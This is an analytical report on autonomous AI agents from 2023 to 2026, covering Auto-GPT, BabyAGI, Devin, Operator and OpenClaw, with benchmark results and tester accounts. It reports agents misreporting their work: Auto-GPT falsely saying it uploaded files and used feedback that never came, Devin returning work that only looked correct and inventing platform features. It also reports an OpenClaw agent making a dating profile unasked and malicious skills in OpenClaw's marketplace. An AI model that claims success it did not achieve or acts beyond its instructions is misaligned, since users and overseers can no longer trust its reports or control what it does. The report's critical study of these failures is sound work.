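# Autonomous AI agents that fell short of their launch promises, 2023 to 2026

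## What is an autonomous agent, and when has one fallen short?

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, receiving the result of each action before choosing the next. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. An agent is supposed to book a flight, for example, rather than just describe how to book one, as a chatbot can.

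Between March 2023 and January 2025, hobbyists, start-ups and large AI companies released several products built on this idea that did much less than their launches suggested. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were free programs meant to pursue any goal a user typed in. Devin was meant to do the work of a software engineer. Two small devices, the Humane Ai Pin and the Rabbit R1, were meant to take over errands that people do on a smartphone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

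That record has two possible explanations. Agents may have a lasting weakness in completing long tasks reliably, which the early products exposed. Or agents may be improving quickly, and people bought the early products a few years too soon. Choosing between these explanations requires clear definitions, starting with "agent", which companies have used loosely. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) attended an Anthropic developer conference where every talk used the word dozens of times before one speaker, Hannah Moran, defined it as "models using tools in a loop".

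Her definition describes how an agent works, while OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described what the customer gets, an AI that does work for you independently. That wording is imprecise because independence comes in degrees. By default, Auto-GPT asked its user to approve every step, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explained in 2023. It also had a separate "continuous mode" for running without approval. OpenAI trained Operator, its first agent for using websites, to hand control back to the user for logins and payments. Both count as agents under her definition, however often a person has to step in.

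The mechanical definition also excludes workflows, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes from agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. Workflows are more predictable, but agents can handle jobs whose steps nobody could have listed beforehand, and developers promised that their products of 2023 to 2025 would do jobs of that kind.

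### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text, so it cannot search for a flight or save a file on its own. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, sends it prompts, carries out the actions specified in its output, stores notes and gives it access to tools. A tool is any function the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a web search or a command that writes a file.

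Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on 3 March and save the details to a file. The scaffold assembles a prompt containing the request, a list of two tools (one searches for flights, the other writes files) and instructions for calling them.

On the first turn, the model produces a short text with the name of the search tool, the two cities and the date. Nothing happens outside the model until the scaffold recognises the format and runs the search. The search returns three flights, one at £71 with a change in Madrid and two direct ones at £94 and £120. The scaffold adds these results to the end of the prompt.

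For the second turn, the scaffold sends the model the whole lengthened prompt, which is the model's only record of the first turn. The £71 flight is the cheapest but is not direct, so a competent model outputs a request for the file-writing tool with the details of the £94 flight. The scaffold writes the file and adds a line to the prompt confirming that it exists.

On the third turn, the model's input contains the request, the search results and the confirmation, and the model outputs a message that the job is finished. The scaffold stops when it receives that message.

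The agent loop is this cycle of prompting the model, carrying out the action it picks and feeding back the result. Real scaffolds also limit the number of turns, because a model that never produces the finishing message would otherwise run, and cost money, forever.

Another weakness in the example is that the confirmation shows only that a file exists, not whether it contains the right flight. If the model had picked the £71 flight on the second turn, the third turn would have looked exactly the same. Anthropic advises developers to give an agent "ground truth" from its surroundings at every step, and warns that errors can compound. An automated test can often supply that truth for a programming job, but somebody has to build a check or look at the file to know whether the agent chose the flight the user would have wanted.

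A computer-use agent runs the same loop with different inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop in the system behind Operator. The scaffold adds a screenshot to the prompt, and the model reasons in text about what to do next and then outputs a click, a scroll or some typing. A new screenshot shows the result. Such an agent is attractive because it can use the same website as everyone else, so it needs no special connection to the airline's system.

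Scaffolds can be very small. The first version of BabyAGI had fewer than 150 lines of code, according to Latent Space. Neither it nor Auto-GPT involved training a new model; both sent prompts to models that OpenAI already sold. Yohei Nakajima, the investor who wrote BabyAGI, did not connect his original version to tools that would act on its answers, though other developers did so later (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Anyone with some programming skill could therefore build an agent within days of a new model's release, but the agent's quality depended heavily on the model.

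### Long tasks, time horizons and reliability

Finding one flight is a short task. At launch, developers often promised that their agents could do much longer ones, such as running a business or building software from start to finish. A long task is work that takes a skilled person hours or more and can't be split into independent parts.

The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them side by side. Similarly, an agent that looks up ten thousand flights has done many short tasks rather than a long one. Debugging a complicated system is a long task because each repair exposes a new fault, which makes sense only to someone who knows what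 has already been tried.

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the prediction comes from a curve fitted to the agent's results. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

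The figure measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can keep running by itself. An agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time or spend all night failing at it. The "experts" are human testers whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, who know their trade but have never seen the project. An employee who has worked on the same code for three years might need far less time.

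A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, which affects how useful a 50% success rate is. Two agents could each average 50% across ten kinds of travel request. One might always succeed at five kinds and always fail at the other five, while the other succeeds on half of its attempts at every kind. A customer could soon learn which jobs to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did.

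Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds, over repeated attempts at one task and over similar tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency over repeated attempts. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

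An agent that fails at everything gets a perfect score for consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change slightly, such as when a user asks for the "lowest non-stop fare" instead of the "cheapest direct flight". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety is how much damage the agent does when it breaks a rule. A capable agent can do worse on any of these dimensions than a limited agent does within its limits.

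### What a launch promises

Judging whether an agent fell short requires knowing what it was supposed to do. A launch promise is what a reasonable buyer would expect from the maker's explicit statements, demonstration and published scores at launch. Not every launch had all three. For example, the launch statements for the Ai Pin and the R1 contain no scores.

Different parts of a launch promise can suggest different levels of ability. When the start-up Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, Scott Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. The demonstrations showed Devin building a website and completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The same announcement reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of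 SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real faults and requests from open-source software projects.

The title and videos would have led a buyer to expect Devin to work like a colleague, although anyone who understood the benchmark would have expected it to fail most of the time. It seems fair to give more weight to the title and videos, because few customers know what a SWE-bench percentage means for their own work. The published score does count in Cognition's favour, because it gave anyone who looked a reason for doubt.

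OpenAI launched Operator with a sweeping definition of an agent as something that will execute a task you give it, but the demonstration was modest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three colleagues had Operator reserve a table, buy tickets and order groceries. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) that these tasks are already easy without an agent. OpenAI also called the product a research preview and warned that it had difficulty with slideshows and calendars.

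Sometimes the press states a promise that the company only implied. SiliconANGLE's headline *Humane unveils an AI-powered wearable smart pin that could replace your phone* (2023) went further than the wording of Humane's own statement. But Humane (2023) had described a standalone device with its own phone number and no apps to download or manage, so readers could reasonably conclude that they might leave their phones at home.

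A product can improve on earlier technology and still fall short of its promise. Devin's 13.86% was, by Wu's account, about seven times the previous best of 1.96%, but it still left about 86 of every 100 problems unsolved. Anthropic's computer-use feature, released that October, also set a record. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) nevertheless called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The two products had similarly low scores on their respective benchmarks, but Anthropic had promised much less. One would also expect to find products that set records and still disappoint early on a steep trend, so disappointment alone cannot settle which of the two readings is right.

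### Three causes of failure

Products fall short for different reasons, and the flight example can illustrate each of them.

- Model failure, where the underlying model could not do the task: the agent saves the £71 flight because the model overlooks the word "direct".
- Product failure, where hardware, speed, price, design or blocked access spoils the result, whatever the model could do: the model would pick the right flight, but the airline's website shuts out automated visitors.
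- False claim, where what the maker shipped or showed was not what the maker described: the company advertises an agent that can use any airline's website, and sells a fixed script that works on one.

Only model failures bear directly on whether agents have a lasting weakness. A better model may fix them, but if better models keep failing in the same way, that is evidence of a lasting weakness. A hardware problem such as a weak battery would remain even with a better model. A false claim is evidence about the company that made it, since the agent it described did not exist.

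It can be hard to tell a model failure from a product failure. While building an agent for SWE-bench, engineers at Anthropic found that the model kept getting file locations wrong after it had moved to a different folder. This looked like a model failure, but the mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to accept only complete file paths. The same model had been capable of the work all along, so this was a design fault and therefore a product failure. An outside tester, who sees only that the agent edited the wrong file, could not have known this. One product can also fail from all three causes at once.

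### The launches, March 2023 to January 2025

The dates below refer to the first public release or announcement. Some customers waited months longer. rabbit opened advance sales in January 2024 with *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, for a device due to ship from late March, and Devin began with a waiting list. The wording for Auto-GPT comes from the launch post by its creator, Toran Bruce Richards, which Soter reproduced in a newsletter. The Ai Pin fits the definition of an agent least well, because Humane mostly described software that would pass each request to the right service.

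| Date | Product | Maker | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT | Toran Bruce Richards (Significant Gravitas) | A "fully autonomous AI" that takes whatever task you like | Soter |
| 2 April 2023 | BabyAGI | Yohei Nakajima | Pursues a broad goal by itself; the trial goal was to start and grow a company | Latent Space |
| 9 November 2023 | Ai Pin | Humane | A standalone wearable assistant that does away with apps | Humane |
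| 9 January 2024 | R1 | rabbit | Operates your apps for you and handles "most of one's digital errands" | rabbit |
| 12 March 2024 | Devin | Cognition | The first AI software engineer | Wu |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (test release) | Anthropic | Uses a computer the way people do, with errors | Anthropic |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (research preview) | OpenAI | Carries out tasks on the web independently | OpenAI |

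## Why did Auto-GPT and BabyAGI fail at the jobs people gave them?

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, on 14 March 2023. By 2 April, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were both on GitHub, where programmers share code. Both came from outside AI laboratories. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, ran a company in Edinburgh that adapted video game techniques for other industries. Yohei Nakajima, the investor who created BabyAGI, told Kahn that he was new to GitHub.

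Their first demonstrations were still ambitious. According to Latent Space, Richards presented an AI meant to "autonomously develop and run businesses with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder, to write business plans and marketing copy, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend named the result BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Nakajima did not mean the name as a claim to have built one, and soon concluded that the program was better suited to working through tasks than to founding companies.

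Enthusiasts were less careful. They posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads and reported using Auto-GPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. One person gave a copy of Auto-GPT, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, 22 days after its release, according to *Agents on the Brain*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. That was more than the widely used programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had about 12,000. Giving a star takes one click, so these numbers measure interest rather than use.

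Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, warned in the instructions that came with Auto-GPT's code that the program was "just an experiment", was expensive to run and might do badly in complex business settings. It invited anyone who found otherwise to send in their results. But it opened the same instructions by promising that Auto-GPT would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". A careful reader would have known not to rely on the program, though the company had promised much more than an experiment in that opening and in the demonstration.

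### What happened inside each program

To start Auto-GPT, a user typed a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent. The program put these at the top of a prompt, followed by a list of commands and a required format for the reply. In each reply, the model wrote short passages labelled thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, then named one command. *How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities*, a guide to both programs from the software company SEP, lists searching Google, opening web pages, reading and writing files, and running code among the commands.

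The user could approve the command by typing "y", approve the next hundred with "y -100", stop the program, or type feedback. The scaffold then ran the command, stored the result, and began the next step by sending the goals again.

GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a run of dozens of steps could easily exceed it. Auto-GPT therefore kept a record outside the prompt and copied back only the entries closest in meaning to the current step. It also erased that record at the start of every run, except with one of its storage options.

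The criticism passage was a weak safeguard because the same model wrote it in the same reply as the command, with no new information. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) includes one step from a simulated shopping trip for a folding storage box measuring 60x40x40cm. A smaller model had suggested a box whose truncated listing gave a size starting with 40x40. GPT-4 accepted the suggestion, stated that the size matched and entered "N/A" for the criticism. The box may have come in other sizes, but neither model had checked.

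BabyAGI was simpler. It kept a list of tasks and sent the model three prompts in a repeating cycle. The first contained the user's objective, the top task and the results of related earlier tasks, and the model wrote an answer. The second contained that answer and the current list, with a request for new tasks. The third contained a request to put the list in order and the instruction "Do not remove any tasks".

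Without tools, the model could respond to a task such as "research our competitors" only by writing text that resembled research results. LangChain, a company whose software links prompts together, made its own version of BabyAGI, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

### How a run went wrong

SEP printed parts of a BabyAGI run whose objective was to write a short history of neural nets, the technology behind language models. In the first cycle, the model proposed seven sensible tasks, from researching the origins of neural nets to editing and revising the summary. Six cycles later, there were 19 tasks, including tasks on drug discovery, climate modelling and the ethics of autonomous weapons. None was to write the history, and the editing task had disappeared.

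The design made this kind of growth likely. Each cycle removed one task and added any the model proposed, so a list of *L* tasks grew to *L* + *n*(*k* − 1) after *n* cycles with an average of *k* new tasks each. At three new tasks per cycle, seven tasks become 19 after six cycles. The list could shrink only in cycles where the model proposed nothing new, and the program used its second prompt to request new tasks every time. The objective was to produce a short history, but no part of the program compared the size of the list with the size of the job.

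Nakajima's original code had no stopping point. LangChain's guide to its own version, *BabyAGI*, describes a loop that ends when the task list is empty or the program reaches a maximum number of cycles. With a list that kept growing, the program was likely to stop only at the maximum.

Auto-GPT could go wrong in more ways because it had tools. Suppose a user asks it to compare the prices of three dehumidifiers, save a one-page report and stop. The model searches the web and opens a shop's website. The page is too long for the prompt, so the scaffold uses GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, to summarise it. The summary leaves out one of the prices.

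Ten steps later, the original search is no longer in the prompt. The scaffold retrieves some stored notes about dehumidifiers, but not the one recording that this search had found no price. The model outputs the same search again and gets the same results, with nothing in the prompt to show that it is repeating itself. Eventually it writes the report with a plausible but invented price of £149. In its criticism passage, the model writes that prices should be accurate, and it adds a step to the plan to ask customers for their opinions. A user who typed "y -100" at the start may pay for a hundred steps, even if the report was best after the tenth.

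That run is made up, but testers reported each kind of fault it shows. SEP found that both programs drifted from their objectives and put finished tasks back on the list. Sequoia Capital observed agents inventing a step and then getting stuck on it because they received so little outside feedback. One bad result could also spoil everything after it, since later steps treated it as true.

### What testers found

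Avram Piltch, an editor at the computing website Tom's Hardware, tried both programs in April 2023 and described his sessions in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. His best result came from asking Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an imaginary web design company. He told the program that the company did not collect or sell user data and included stopping as one of the goals.

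After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had three web pages. Under the privacy policy, the company might collect several types of personal information, which contradicted his instructions. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers who did not exist. The model also output a message that it had successfully uploaded the files to a server, although he had given it no login details and knew of no command for uploading.

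In another session, Auto-GPT was writing a guide to the Windows 11 Start menu when the model proposed testing a draft on a group of users. Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the model reported that it had refined the guide "based on the feedback received", though the text had hardly changed. He also asked BabyAGI for five such guides. It wrote the first, replaced the whole list and started again at number one, and he had to stop it by hand.

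Piltch thought the biggest problem was that the agents never asked follow-up questions. He admitted giving Auto-GPT too little information to build a good website, but said a human designer would have asked him for more. He overstated the problem when he wrote that users had no chance to step in before the end, because Auto-GPT users could type feedback after every action. His trials show how the programs failed, but he ran too few to establish how often.

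*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions that are tedious rather than difficult for people. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Every question has one short answer, so software can mark the results. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps and at most one tool, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number. One co-author worked for AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be hostile to it.

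| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245 questions) | Level 3 (75 questions) | Minutes per question, Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

Auto-GPT did better than GPT-4 alone at Level 1, as expected, since GPT-4 alone could not look anything up. At Level 2, it answered only one of 245 questions correctly, fewer than GPT-4 answered from memory, and took nearly 12 minutes per question, slightly longer than a person. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports similar overall scores on the questions whose answers are secret, with 5% for Auto-GPT and 4% for GPT-4 alone.

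None of these tasks required hours of connected work. Even the Level 3 questions took people less than 18 minutes on average. Auto-GPT had trouble with tasks far shorter than running a business.

### What became of the two projects

Both projects later moved away from their original designs. Auto-GPT, now spelled AutoGPT, is still popular, with 187,900 GitHub stars on 1 November 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. But its main product is now a platform where users build agents by connecting blocks that each perform a single action, according to SourcePulse's *AutoGPT by Significant-Gravitas*. This is closer to a workflow than to a program that takes any goal and works out how to achieve it. The original agent remains as a separate part of the code.

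The most obvious fault in Nakajima's original BabyAGI was that its task list could keep growing. He fixed this in BabyCatAGI, a program of about 300 lines that wrote its task list once and then worked through it, according to the software company E2B. BabyCatAGI also recorded which earlier results each task depended on, had a search tool and combined everything into a final report. A false answer to the first task could still make the later results wrong. Nakajima later archived the original BabyAGI and reused the name for a different framework, according to *BabyAGI*, an entry in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

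### Was the loop or the model at fault?

Nakajima could fix the growing list without a better model, so that part of the failure came from the design, which this report calls a product failure. The GAIA results also suggest a problem with Auto-GPT's design. GPT-4 answered about twice as many Level 1 questions with plugins chosen by a person as it did inside Auto-GPT, so it was capable of more than Auto-GPT got out of it. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the cause was the way Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 and the settings it used, and thought it needed retesting. The comparison is a little unfair to Auto-GPT, because choosing the right tools is part of the job and a person did that for GPT-4 in the plugin test.

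*AutoGen* (2023) similarly reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow instructions on a set of small browser tasks. AutoGen's developers were presenting a rival framework, however, so they had a reason to find fault.

A better way to separate the two causes is to keep the loop the same and change the model. Yang and colleagues did this with four models in two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent had to buy a described item from a copy of a shopping site with about 1.2 million products, and it succeeded only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price were all correct. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, the agent had to complete tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop. The last row of the table shows small models trained specifically for each environment.

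| Model | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Trained for the task, no Auto-GPT | 22.7% | 30.6% |

In ALFWorld, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the success rate more than sixfold with the same loop and tasks. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero in WebShop because it could not produce replies in the format the scaffold needed to carry them out. Design still mattered a little, since Yang and colleagues got poor results until they added one to three examples of how to use each tool.

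Yang and colleagues also tried adding suggestions from the small trained models to the prompt. In ALFWorld, these suggestions were often repetitive and useless. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 7.5% to 3%, while GPT-4's rose slightly to 51.5%. GPT-4 was better at ignoring bad suggestions, which may explain why a stronger model helps so much in a loop, where an agent's own earlier mistakes can return in later prompts.

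Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had potential for practical use, which seems generous because GPT-4 made a purchase in 68% of the WebShop tasks and about two-thirds of those purchases were wrong. The tests were also small, and each model ran only once in plain Auto-GPT, so GPT-4's narrow lead over the trained shopping model means little. However, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld is far too large to be chance.

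By 2025, newer models scored much higher on GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models in two scaffolds on 165 GAIA questions. GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in April 2025, scored 49.7% in one scaffold and 50.3% in the other, about ten times Auto-GPT's overall score of roughly 5%. The choice of scaffold made almost no difference for GPT-4.1, but it mattered more for Claude Opus 4, which scored 64.8% in one and 57.6% in the other. The lower-scoring run also cost two and a half times as much. The two runs may also have used different settings for how much the model reasoned.

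The improvement since 2023 is harder to interpret than it looks. Neither scaffold was Auto-GPT, and the answers to those 165 questions were public, so some may be in the newer models' training data. But many answers would have to have leaked to explain a tenfold rise.

#### OpenClaw, a similar loop with stronger models

OpenClaw, a free agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, is the closest successor to Auto-GPT in spirit. Users send it jobs through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. Steinberger added the first code on 25 November 2025, and the project got 196,000 GitHub stars in under three months, according to Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in February that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. A foundation now maintains OpenClaw and released version 2.0 in August.

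OpenClaw works much like Auto-GPT. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a repeated cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory. In the tests for *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by students, the cycle continued until the model marked the task complete or time ran out, which is much the same weak stopping rule as in 2023. OpenClaw's memory is even simpler than Auto-GPT's, since it is kept in text files that the user can open and edit.

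The technology publisher O'Reilly compared the two programs and said OpenClaw's one critical advantage was better models. None of its parts were new, but by early 2026 models could use one tool after another and recover from their errors. This is an enthusiastic user's judgement, not an experimental result, but some data supports it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) collects results from ClawsBench, a benchmark of workspace tasks, for several models running in OpenClaw with the same settings. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 63% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 at 53% and the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 39%. As with Auto-GPT in 2023, changing only the model changed the results a lot.

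These results suggest that a simple loop was not bound to fail, because a program with plain text files for memory and no outside check on its work can now finish many office tasks. Auto-GPT's main problem in 2023 was therefore probably its model's mistakes, which its design made worse.

The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because OpenClaw adds features to the old loop as well as using a newer model. It can start other agents, exchange messages with them and wait for them to finish, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). It also runs jobs on a schedule and can load written instructions, called skills, for particular kinds of work. Developers now train models specifically to use tools, so the models differ in more than general ability. A cleaner experiment would put a 2026 model into the April 2023 version of Auto-GPT, and the original GPT-4 into OpenClaw.

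Auto-GPT reached 100,000 GitHub stars faster than almost any project before it, yet it hardly worked, so an agent's popularity doesn't show that it can do its job. OpenClaw has also had serious problems. O'Reilly reported that researchers had found 135,000 copies exposed to the open internet and more than 800 malicious skills in its marketplace. One user's agent created a dating profile for him and started screening matches without being asked. On ClawsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate of the three models, but its rate of unsafe actions was 23%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

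People also ask less of OpenClaw. Its users mostly have it sort email, manage calendars, run scripts and review code, and they can correct it in the same chat when something goes wrong. Richards demonstrated an agent meant to build up businesses by itself, which would take months of connected decisions. Success at sorting email is weak evidence that the same loop could build a business, even with a much better model.

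## How far was Devin from the AI software engineer its maker announced?

Agents are better suited to writing software than to running a business, because they can run the code they write and read any error messages. Cognition's founders chose software partly for this reason, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post. Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, all gold medallists at an international programming contest for school pupils, founded the company in November 2023 and announced Devin the following March.

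Users send Devin a task through a website or the workplace messaging app Slack. Devin works on its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and sends back a link to the result.

### What Cognition promised

Wu wrote that Cognition's advances in "long-term reasoning and planning" let Devin handle thousands of decisions. He said it could recall what it needed at every step, learn over time and fix its mistakes. In one demonstration, meant to show that it could learn unfamiliar technologies, Devin read a blog post and then produced images with hidden messages in them. In others, it repaired the code for a programming book and, given a link to a research project, set up the training of a language model.

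On the same day, Cognition (2024) posted on social media that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies and had "completed real jobs on Upwork".

Most people had to join a waiting list, so they could judge Devin only by its videos and benchmark score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Devin* (2024), wrote that he would assume by default that all demonstrations were "supremely cherry-picked". The score was easier to examine because Cognition published Devin's code changes and the software it used to evaluate them.

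### What the SWE-bench score measured

The 2,294 problems in SWE-bench come from projects written in Python. Each pairs an issue (a fault report or request posted on GitHub) with the change that resolved it. The change must come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

The system under test receives the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, but not the test, and has to write its own change. Software then applies that change, adds the hidden test and runs the tests for that problem. The system gets credit only if they all pass.

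Cognition ran Devin on 570 problems, a random quarter of the benchmark, according to the company's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). Devin solved 79 of them, the 13.86% that Wu reported, and failed the other 491. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the full benchmark would probably have given a similar result.

The previous best of 1.96% came from Anthropic's Claude 2, with a separate search program choosing the files it would edit. Claude 2 scored 4.80% when researchers told it which files needed changing. Devin had to find the files itself, but it could run its code, read the errors and try again for up to 45 minutes, while Claude 2 wrote its changes without an agent loop. Cognition acknowledged that neither earlier score was strictly comparable to Devin's.

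The chance to try again probably explains part of Devin's lead, since 72% of its successful runs took more than ten minutes. In one of them, Devin copied a faulty fix suggested in the issue, then corrected the line after the tests produced errors.

In two of the failures that Cognition published, Devin did not make every change required. One problem required changing four comparison operators in a mathematics package, but Devin changed only one operator, and in the wrong part of the code. The other required adding the same option to every function that loaded a dataset. Devin added it correctly to several but missed two, so the whole attempt failed.

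Cognition also gave Devin the hidden test at the start, on a sample of 100 problems, and its success rate rose to 23%. Some of the original failures were therefore caused by the benchmark. One problem's test, for example, required an error message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed. But Devin still failed 77 of the 100 problems even with the test available to run as often as it needed.

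Many of the successful changes were one line long. SWE-bench is a fair test of small, useful repairs to large projects, but it couldn't show whether Devin could carry out a task requiring thousands of decisions. Cognition published no score for tasks of that size.

Devin also soon lost the record. On 18 April 2024, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter by the software engineer Gergely Orosz, reported that an open-source tool had already outperformed Devin.

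### The dispute over the Upwork video

Cognition invited viewers of its Upwork video to watch Devin "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks". Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video frame by frame and published his findings on 9 April 2024. He accused Cognition of lying, because the video did not show Devin completing a freelance job or getting paid for one (Internet of Bugs, 2024).

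The client, a computer vision engineer called Felipe, had advertised for help running existing AI models that detect road damage. He wanted detailed instructions for running them on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of his advertisement, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to "figure it out", according to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. Felipe later made his own video explaining what was wrong with the result.

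In Cognition's video, Devin appeared to find and fix faults in the client's code. Brown found that Devin was fixing errors it had made itself, and 80 Level noted that one of the faulty files did not exist in the client's project until Devin created it. Brown argued that the project's instructions already contained the command Devin needed to run.

Brown then reproduced Devin's result in about 36 minutes. He estimated from the video that Devin had taken at least six hours and perhaps more than a day. The comparison slightly favors Brown, since he had already studied the solution, and an agent that works overnight may be useful even if it is slower than a person. But Cognition's edits to the video hid how long the work took.

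Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* (2025), quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" before criticising Cognition's description of it. Shawn Wang, a developer and writer known as swyx, had used Devin and was more positive. He found it slow, expensive, bad at design and clumsy with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, but the best coding agent he had seen. He later joined Cognition.

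Cognition's team responded to Brown's video with clarifications, according to Turing Post. The following week, Orosz reported under the headline "Devin reversing ambitious claims" that the company had toned down expectations.

Brown was right about the main point, that the client asked for instructions and Cognition's video shows Devin writing code instead. It is less clear that Devin failed to understand the problem, as 80 Level wrote, because it never received the part of the advertisement that stated what the client wanted. The people who shortened the request and then described the job as done were responsible for the mistake.

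### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition opened Devin to engineering teams in December 2024 for $500 a month. A month later, three people at Answer.AI, a research company that regularly tests AI programming tools, published the results of their own trial. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists 20 tasks from their work that they tried with Devin, with a verdict on each.

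| Type of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin's first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, told the tester which menus to click to grant access, and delivered a correct spreadsheet in about an hour. The tester spent only a few minutes on the task. Johno Whitaker then had Devin build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, and managed the whole job from his phone.

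The third success was more doubtful. Devin researched how to build a program that would summarise a day's chat messages and email the summary. Its sample code was not entirely correct, but the tester wanted only a general idea and found it useful.

Some of Devin's failures were obvious. It got stuck trying to extract an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, and eventually stopped. Other failures looked like successes at first. When a tester asked for a simple colour theme for a website, Devin returned a page that seemed to work. The tester had to edit the theme to discover that it had no effect and that the page was using the default colours. In a security review of fewer than 700 lines of code, Devin found some real weaknesses but also reported others that did not exist. The testers called that result inconclusive.

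#### An impossible request

One tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a service that runs software online, so that they could share one local database for testing. He didn't know at the time that Railway does not support this.

Devin spent more than a day trying one approach after another and making up Railway features that would have allowed them to work. A human engineer might have tried for an hour or two, but would then have reported that Railway couldn't do it and perhaps suggested a separate database that all the applications could reach.

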